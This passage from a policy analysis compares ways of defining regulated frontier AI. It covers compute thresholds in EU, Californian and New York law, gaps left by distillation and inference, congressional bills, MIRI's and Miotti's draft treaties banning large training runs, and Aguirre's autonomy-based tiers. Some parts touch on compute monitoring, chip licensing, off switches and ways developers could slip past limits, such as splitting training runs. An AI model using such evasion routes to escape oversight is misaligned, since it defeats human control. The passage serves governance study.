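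These trends create reasons both to raise a threshold and to lower it. A regulator who wants to focus on the most advanced models has to raise it, or the number of covered models will grow into the hundreds. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a ban is meant to stop a dangerous ability from existing, however many companies could produce it, so its threshold would have to come down as methods improve.

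Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, covering models trained with compute close to that of the largest run so far. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which might suit a regulator with a fixed staff. In a ban, however, the legality of one company's project would depend on how much compute its rivals had used, so a larger run by one company would make the others' existing plans lawful.

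### Distillation and longer reasoning

A developer can also improve a model without adding much to its counted compute. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller "student" model on worked answers from a stronger "teacher" model, which took a great deal of computation to train.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 paper, describes how DeepSeek used its large reasoning model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same small model, it solved 47%.

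The extra training took very little computation. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 1.5×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the student's original training. The EU's rules also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but that would be similarly small. Training the teacher took far more computation, but a student's developer who had only paid for access to the teacher would have done none of that training.

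New York's legislature addressed distillation in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distilling DeepSeek's student models would have cost far less.

Longer reasoning at run time raises ability without more training. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published three results on the same mathematics competition. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The parameters were the same each time, so the training compute was also the same.

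Developers can plan to use less compute in training and more at run time. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that for some tasks a developer could cut training compute to about a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at run time. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP on those tasks. The extra running cost would limit how many people could use the model this way, but someone with one valuable goal might be willing to pay it.

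### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

The best-known case against these laws is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written when she led the research laboratory Cohere For AI. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be a good guide. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard. By the formula above, Falcon took about five times as much compute.

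Hooker also objects that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so a threshold set above every existing model is partly a guess about the future. She recommends thresholds that adjust over time, a risk index that combines compute with other measures, and clear rules on which operations count towards the total. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

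Heim and Koessler, writing the same year, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that algorithmic progress will weaken it. They argue that regulators still need an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute serves this purpose better than the alternatives. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safety measures it needs. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, and regulators can use other criteria to look for dangerous models below it.

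That is a good defence of the EU's law, which has both a right of rebuttal and a power of designation. It is weaker for California's SB 53, which cannot cover a model below the compute threshold. It does not support a ban that defines prohibited models by compute alone, because such a ban would have no second stage to correct the filter's mistakes. Until lawmakers changed the threshold, the ban would prohibit harmless models above it and allow dangerous ones below it.

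More recent work focuses on inference, the computation used to run a model. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the effect of scaling up inference depends on how companies use it. If they use it mainly to run finished models, it could derail governance that relies on training-compute thresholds. If they use it inside the laboratory to produce better training data, the consequences are harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement in which each model helps train a stronger one.

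*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, based on something like their spending on AI research. A company would then stay covered even if it used distillation or longer reasoning. This approach can support laws that require large companies to manage their risks, but it helps a ban much less, because a ban still has to specify what a company must not build.

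### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, three proposals in the US Congress would regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The definition of a covered model would therefore matter more under these proposals than in California, where the main duty is disclosure.

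The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to the state definitions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to FPF, that draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million. FPF does not list the compute threshold among the draft's notable differences from the state laws. The revenue requirement would exempt a well-funded new company with no sales, even if it trained the largest model in the world.

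The July bill included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues consider the revised version the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to a ban because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A developer could not tell from that description whether a particular model needs a licence.

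The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The sponsors' announcement of its outline, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier models" without giving a threshold. The bill would create emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and rules that adapt as the technology changes. Using that authority would require a judgement about danger, even if a numerical threshold determined which models the regulator monitored.

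### The six systems under the enacted laws

| System | Counted training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | 2×10^24 FLOP | Outside | Outside |
| B, the question-answerer | 5×10^26 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |
| C, the tool-using agent | 5×10^26 FLOP, all from System B | Underlying model treated as B | Underlying model treated as B |
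| D, the retrained open model | 8.2×10^24 FLOP in total | Below the presumption, but the Commission could designate it | Outside |
| E, the agent team | 8.2×10^24 FLOP, all from System D | Same as D | Outside |
| F, the verified grid controller | 2×10^26 FLOP for the planning model | Planning model above the threshold, but perhaps never on the market | Planning model is a frontier model |

System A is below both thresholds and too specialised to be a general-purpose model. Biden's order would probably have required its developer to report it, because its training used 20 times the special limit of 10^23 for biological data. That limit was a reasonable way to watch for biological weapons research, but in a ban on general agents it would cover one of the systems that drafters most want to exempt.

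Systems B and C show that these thresholds do not measure agency. C adds memory, internet access and a week of independent work to B, but no training. A ban at 10^26 operations would prohibit both, even though B only answers questions.

The compute threshold does not distinguish System B from System C, but EU law has some separate rules for System C as a whole. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act does not define an agent, and that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. The duties that apply to the system depend mostly on its intended use, such as screening job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues add that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. The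 voluntary code of practice for systemic-risk models also calls for developers to test their models with tools and scaffolds.

System D stays below 10^25 FLOP even if regulators, applying the rules on modified models, add the original training to the second firm's reinforcement learning. But if the true total were 30% higher than the estimate, it would be about 1.07×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities, but California has no similar power.

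System E has the same total as D, however many copies its owner runs. At full speed, its chips would perform about 2.5×10^26 operations in a year, more than twice California's threshold, but none would count because they are inference. A company facing a ban on large training runs could legally invest in a system like this one instead.

System F's controller takes too little computing power to train to reach any threshold, but the general model that designed it is above both the EU and California thresholds. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so they might not cover a model that never leaves a sealed laboratory. California's definition covers anyone who trains a model above the state's threshold, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would make it illegal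 to train the general model, even though the public receives only the controller.

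## The draft treaty that bans large training runs

The European and American laws use training compute to decide which developers have to report to officials. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, would instead ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

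Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the draft treaty in November 2025 as an appendix to their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI companies are not on course to make superintelligence safe before building it, and they want states to postpone building it, perhaps for decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They accept that neither government is ready to sign, and they call their numbers best guesses.

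The draft's numerical limits have been fairly stable. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher described a version that would have required monitoring any group of chips more powerful than eight of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubled this to 16. The November text kept 16 and the same limits on training, as did MIRI's *Summary* (2026) the following May and the conference version of the paper, published in July 2026.

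### Banning the steps towards superintelligence

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a finished system for this ability. Article I bans states from developing such AI by any means, but in practice the agreement works mostly by limiting things that inspectors can measure.

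| What the agreement measures | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a training run | 10^24 FLOP | The run is illegal |
| Computation in a post-training run | 10^23 FLOP | The run is illegal |
| Computation in a training run | 10^22 FLOP | The coalition must approve and may monitor the run |
| Speed of a group of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

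One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100, which is 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A group of chips also counts if it has more memory than 16 H100s. Chips in different buildings count as one group if they work together or have a fast enough connection.

The draft treaty links its training limits to the definition through a rule that AI development exceeding the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

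Suppose inspectors find that a company has secretly trained a model with 3×10^24 FLOP. Without the presumption, an accusing government might have to show that the company was trying to build superintelligence. The company would reply that it wanted a better coding assistant, which might well be true. The government could try to prove that the model was able to destroy humanity, but no acceptable experiment would settle that. With the presumption, the government has to establish only how much computation the company used and that nobody had authorised the training, both of which can be shown with chip records and paperwork.

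Unlike the EU's presumption, MIRI's comes with no right of rebuttal, so a developer with a harmless project has to get permission beforehand.

A mistake could also have much more serious consequences than under EU law. Article XII allows states to act against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force. Combined with the presumption, this could make an unauthorised training run grounds for an attack. Each response must be necessary and proportionate, and the coalition's Executive Council reviews it, but the developer's innocent purpose would be no defence.

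The presumption applies only to training that exceeds the limits. If someone found a way to build superintelligence with 10^21 FLOP, Article I would still prohibit it, but a government would have to prove what the system could do or what its developer wanted.

### Miotti's 2023 compute cap

The figure of 10^24 FLOP also appears in an earlier draft by Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written at the AI company Conjecture. Miotti calls it the Moratorium Threshold. Developers could build models between a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold if they followed safeguards such as outside audits.

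A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use. Miotti defines human-level AI as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which System B, the question-answerer, arguably achieves already. The treaty has no presumption to help a government apply this clause, so the parties would have to argue about how wide a variety is enough.

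Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using a model above the threshold. GPT-4, released seven months before the draft, already exceeded that threshold more than tenfold, so every state that joined would have had to stop people using it. MIRI's agreement allows existing models to stay in use.

The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do much of their training in faster, less precise 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and they could dispute how many of those operations count. MIRI's text uses the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

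*Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, recommends that the United States and Britain start with national caps, and that the first country to adopt one draft the global treaty. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Akash Wasil would let a single multinational consortium build models above 10^24 FLOP, while Bilge would give a joint laboratory the same privilege above 10^23. MIRI's draft creates no such laboratory, although its authors say a globally monitored project might come before the restrictions end.

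### 10^24 FLOP in chip-days

An H100 can perform about 1.98×10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If a training run operates at half that speed, each chip completes about 8.5×10^19 operations a day, and 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. Scher and colleagues use the same assumptions.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
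| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of top speed, the total rises to about 29,000 chip-days. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a run at the limit would cost between $560,000 and $1.4 million. Many start-ups could afford that, so a ban at this level would affect far more companies than the few that the EU and California mainly meant to cover.

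The monitoring threshold is lower still, at 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would cost less than $6,000 on the first set of assumptions. Anyone planning a larger run would have to submit all the code, give the coalition's staff access to the data, and get written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both on site.

The 16-chip rule is meant to stop people from crossing the limits in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists owned that many, and 16 undeclared chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule is much less effective for the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in 73 days.

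A lower limit on chips would help, and the paper says that a limit of eight might be necessary. But small groups of chips are hard to find. Intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, but the paper predicts that the search will become quite difficult below 100 H100s.

### Existing models and the current frontier

One objection is that the limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the training compute that leading developers already use. System B, at 5×10^26 FLOP, is 500 times the limit. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

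The agreement does not require anyone to delete models that existed before it. Many are open-weight, and a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it can try to stop people from making large improvements to these models. Any further training of them counts as post-training, so the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. They therefore want new models to be smaller than old ones. In the talk, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when it is sensible to brake well before the edge. A low limit also leaves some margin in case algorithms improve. States have accepted limits below their existing arsenals before, when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens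 of large warships.

These are good reasons for caution, at least for anyone who shares the authors' view of the danger. But unlike the warships, which were scrapped, the existing large models would keep running, so the plan depends on their being safe to use. In August 2025 the authors thought this was plausible, because those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence.

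They also acknowledge that states would have to control inference as well as training once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. That would require more intrusive monitoring. An agreement signed in 2028 would leave the models of 2028 in use, so a limit on new training becomes less adequate by itself with each year of delay.

### Permission for narrow systems

A compute limit can also cover scientific models that nobody considers dangerous. Training System A, the protein model, took 2×10^24 FLOP, twice the limit. Under the presumption, training it without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

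The draft treaty allows exemptions. The Coalition Technical Body, the coalition's expert staff, can authorise runs above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. It can also give such projects a presumption of approval if they use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

System A would probably qualify, but its developer could not be sure before applying. The United States and China can each veto an exemption, and either might be tempted to block a rival's drug company. The earlier online draft was easier on applicants. It required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for exemptions, so no single country could block one, and it automatically approved smaller runs if officials did not respond within 30 days.

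Officials would also have to make hard judgments about which models fall within the exempt fields, because the exemptions have no bright line like the 10^24 threshold. A model that reads every medical paper and plans experiments could be described as medical technology, but it might be nearly as general as the systems the treaty is meant to stop.

### Who can change the numbers

Because the limits may need to change quickly, the Technical Body can alter them without a formal amendment, as long as neither the United States nor China vetoes the change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately. That change lasts 30 days, after which the Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, has to approve it.

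This should be much faster than amending a treaty with well over a hundred members. The online draft would have let a majority of its 15-member council approve such changes. The November text gives each of the two leading AI powers a veto, which makes them more likely to join but also lets either one restore a looser limit by waiting out the 30 days.

Scher and colleagues suggest raising the limits only after signs that AI is safer, such as a research field with years of success at making AI do what people intend, but they leave the exact conditions open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements including the main nuclear treaties and found none that set conditions for ending its restrictions once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. But the best evidence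 of lower risk, such as progress in safety research, is hard for governments to verify and easy to dispute.

### Limits on research

A cap on computation would not by itself pause AI development, as Finke also points out, so Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research as well.

The treaty proposal assumes roughly the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues found, a threefold saving in computation each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with 10^23 FLOP in about two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that now takes 16. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the proposal calls wrong even if it were possible. A sudden discovery would be worse, since regulators might have no warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer architecture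 alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Article VIII covers research on training methods that would "significantly" increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce the computation it needs. It also covers research on faster AI chips and on methods for training AI across scattered groups of chips, which could get around the 16-chip rule. Officials would divide this research into a category that governments must monitor and one that they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

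Research is much harder to define than an amount of computation. The earlier online draft covered any improvement to the methods behind leading models, and all AI research outside machine learning. That would have been easier to apply, but it would have covered a student who made training 2% faster. The November wording probably doesn't cover the student, but it is unclear whether a 30% saving counts as dramatic. A researcher may not know in advance, because the size of an improvement often becomes clear only after the experiment.

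The paper responds that an office within the Technical Body would answer researchers' questions and update the boundaries. It also cites American nuclear law, under which some information about weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private laboratory. This is a precedent for restricting research, but a weak one, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

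Checking the ban would be difficult too. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Inspectors would also have a list of approved training techniques, the only ones allowed in runs above 10^22 FLOP. An unfamiliar method in the code for such a run would suggest forbidden research. Smaller experiments would not face this check.

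In the talk, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and said the problem would change if AI systems did most of the research. Interviewing 5,000 people would then reveal much less. When Scher and colleagues wrote the paper, some large technology companies already credited AI with a substantial share of their code.

### The six systems under the MIRI agreement

The result for each system depends heavily on whether its developer trained it before or after the agreement took effect.

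| System | Already trained | Trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | Legal to run | Illegal without an exemption |
| B, the question-answerer | Legal to run | Illegal |
| C, the tool-using agent | Legal to run | Illegal, because training System B is |
| D, the retrained open model | Legal to run | Illegal, even if only the second firm's training comes afterwards |
| E, the agent team | Legal to run in a monitored facility | Illegal to train the underlying model |
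| F, the verified grid controller | Planning model legal to run | Controller legal, but planning model illegal to train |

Like the enacted laws, the agreement treats Systems B and C alike, so anyone may turn an existing System B into System C. Article II's definition of the methods used to create leading models also excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

The second firm's 2×10^23 FLOP of post-training on System D is twice MIRI's separate post-training limit, so it would be illegal even if the open-weight model is old enough to be legal. The same compute makes little difference under the EU and California laws. The firm might try to split the work into 21 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, none of which would need approval. The definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total, so negotiators would need to settle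 that.

System F's controller is small enough to train without permission. Its general planning model, at 2×10^26 FLOP, is 200 times the limit, which applies even in a sealed laboratory. Officials could in principle exempt the model as a safety project, but it is also the kind of large general model that the agreement is meant to prevent.

System E's 8,000 chips are equivalent to about 8,100 H100s, roughly 500 times the limit for an unmonitored group, so inspectors would know where the chips were and could check that nobody was using them for training. One suggested method is to slow the connections between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. But the agents in System E send each other short text messages, which would still get through.

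## Anthony Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Limits on training compute do not distinguish System B, which only answers questions, from System C, an agent that a developer can build from System B. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead describes dangerous AI by its properties. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

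AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Aguirre suggests reading it as "autonomous general intelligence". When he published the essay in March 2025, he thought only humans combined autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI system that had all three could replace people completely, because it could do nearly any job as well as an expert and without supervision.

### The three properties and Tool AI

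A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers never trained it for, and can learn new tasks. Aguirre says GPT-4 has strong generality and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, does not.

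A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does. A general model has to match them across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in late 2024, meets that standard, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre draws the properties as three overlapping circles. The examples below come from different parts of the essay.

| Strong in | Example |
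|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Autonomy and generality | A personal assistant with limited abilities |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car, if it drives as well as an expert |
| Generality and intelligence | An "oracle" that answers expert questions but takes no actions |
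| All three | Full AGI, with no example in 2025 |

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre uses the diagram to identify what he calls Tool AI, which people can use and control. It lies outside the central region where all three circles overlap. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that everything outside the central region is safe.

Tool AI also has to stay under human control, so counting a system's properties is only part of the definition. People should make the important decisions, and where a system acts alone, its developer should state the probability of failure and justify the estimate. Aguirre would even allow a combination of components that is highly general and capable as a whole, as long as people can follow what the components are doing and control the result.

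### Risk tiers and liability

The essay bases five regulatory tiers on the diagram. Several require a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
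| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and controls such as an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either of two computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The three-part test does not ban anything by itself. With official approval, a developer could still train a system that is strong in all three properties, although no one may yet be able to give the guarantees that RT-3 requires before deployment. Only the computing caps in RT-4 are outright prohibitions.

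Regulation on this scale takes years, so in the chapter *How to not build AGI* Aguirre proposes changing liability law first. Companies that create or host a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would owe compensation for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Courts already apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

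A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by claiming a safe harbour on any one of five grounds. The system could be small (in computing terms), weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. For most of these grounds, an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case. A developer relying on small size would only have to supply credible estimates of the computation used to train and run the system.

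This arrangement deals with some of the vagueness in the three properties by requiring the developer to show that a system is narrow. If nobody can tell whether it is, strict liability applies. That is tolerable in a law about who pays for damage, but a criminal court would be much less willing to convict a developer when the system's status is unclear.

### Caps on training and running

Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should manage from AI that they should prohibit, mainly systems that could improve themselves into superintelligence. He wants definitions of the prohibited kind to be "as crisp as possible", but autonomy, generality and intelligence are not crisp properties, so he adds hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system. Officials could adjust both caps. Developers would have to report systems above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

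The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit, and Aguirre noted that no system trained by March 2025 had used that much compute. The tier table refers to any model that "also exceeds" a cap, which could mean only models already strong in all three properties. The chapter is clearer and applies the caps to every AI model.

Foreign inspectors could check the caps far more easily than a system's intelligence. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and Aguirre proposes that each chip should run only with permission from a remote authority, which would license a limited amount of computation at a time. Each chip could also be restricted to connecting with chips on an approved list, which would limit cluster size.

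Aguirre's method of counting would close the distillation gap in the EU's rules. Developers must trace every computation that could have affected the model, including the training of any larger model that supplied its data. A small student model distilled from System B would therefore have all of System B's 5×10^26 FLOP added to its total. But the trace stops where a person has significantly changed the data, so a company might hire people to edit a teacher model's answers and argue that the earlier computation no longer counted.

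The running cap limits speed and the number of copies, which the three-part test does not cover. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the cap would allow a system to use roughly 100,000 of them at full speed. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second to write as fast as a person thinks, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies working at that pace.

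Far fewer copies of a model that reasons at length would fit under the cap. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question in a set of abstract puzzles, which people can solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed would take about 10^20 FLOP per second, so the cap would allow only one copy. That number will rise as developers find ways to get the same answers with less compute, even if the law doesn't change.

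Better methods will weaken the training cap, as they weaken the EU's threshold. Aguirre accepts that the caps may have to be lowered, and that they probably won't stop an AGI capable of serious disruption unless they are quite low. The tiers and liability rules are meant to deal with such systems, so it matters whether anyone can measure autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### Scales of autonomy

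Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. The best-known modern scale, from the engineering association SAE, grades cars from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions.

AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the driving scale. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers don't even share a definition of "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale to agents. Their levels run from A.0, for a system that can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, for one that performs every task without oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*,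 grade an agent by what its user still has to do.

| Feng level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and resolves problems that block the agent |
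| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of their five levels of autonomy. They propose that an independent body certify an agent's maximum level, and that the certificate lapse when the developer changes the agent's tools or environment.

Aguirre's definition depends on what people could easily make a system do, so it can classify a product differently from Feng's scale. A coding assistant that waits for instructions is at level 1 on Feng's scale. Under Aguirre's definition, it is strong in autonomy if the model inside it could work alone for a week once somebody removed the need to wait. Certificates would help customers who want to know how a product behaves, but a ban that relied on them would be easy to avoid, since removing an approval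 step may take a few minutes. Feng and colleagues similarly concede that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as a level 5 agent.

Their proposed test is more useful for Aguirre's purpose. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If the agent completes too few tasks, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. A regulator could use such a test to find out what a system can do alone, although the result would depend on the tasks and success rate chosen. The system would also have to exist before it could be tested.

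Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade efficacy, which is how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A program that controls power stations may do only one job, but a mistake could cut off a city's electricity. None of Aguirre's three circles represents efficacy. He suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This exception is sensible, but by making it he concedes that the number of strong properties can be a poor guide to danger.

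### A score for generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure generality. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people.

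| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

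The project's website gives scores only for these two models, although far more capable ones have come out since. Somebody has to assess the tests' tasks by hand, so a regulator would need staff to keep the scores up to date.

A legislature would also have to choose a passing score. GPT-4, one of Aguirre's examples of strong generality, scored 27%, so a threshold of 90% would describe something quite different from the generality he means. Developers could also easily avoid that threshold by leaving out vision and hearing, which would limit a model's score to 80%. A model that works only with text can still write software or break into a computer.

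The plain average is part of the problem, because it lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough at everything, and compares several ways of combining the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for storing memories. But a ban using that formula would exempt any system that scored zero in one ability, however dangerous its other abilities were.

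Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are truly general. If humans are not, a score based on human abilities measures resemblance to people rather than generality, and a system with a wide range of unfamiliar abilities might score poorly.

### Which humans to compare with

Aguirre rejects "human-level AI" as a definition because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities it means. His own test has some of the same problem, because it defines strong intelligence as performing at the level of a human expert. A program that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but worse than the best ones might or might not meet that standard, depending on which lawyers a court compared it with.

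The essay also uses more than one standard. For the tiers, a general model must reach expert level across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre's "full" AGI must equal or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which no single person can do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a much lower standard, that of a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that comparison group as precise but leaves open whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

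Because the bar is so uncertain, informed people can disagree about whether a system has already passed it. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test. Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* were unconvinced.

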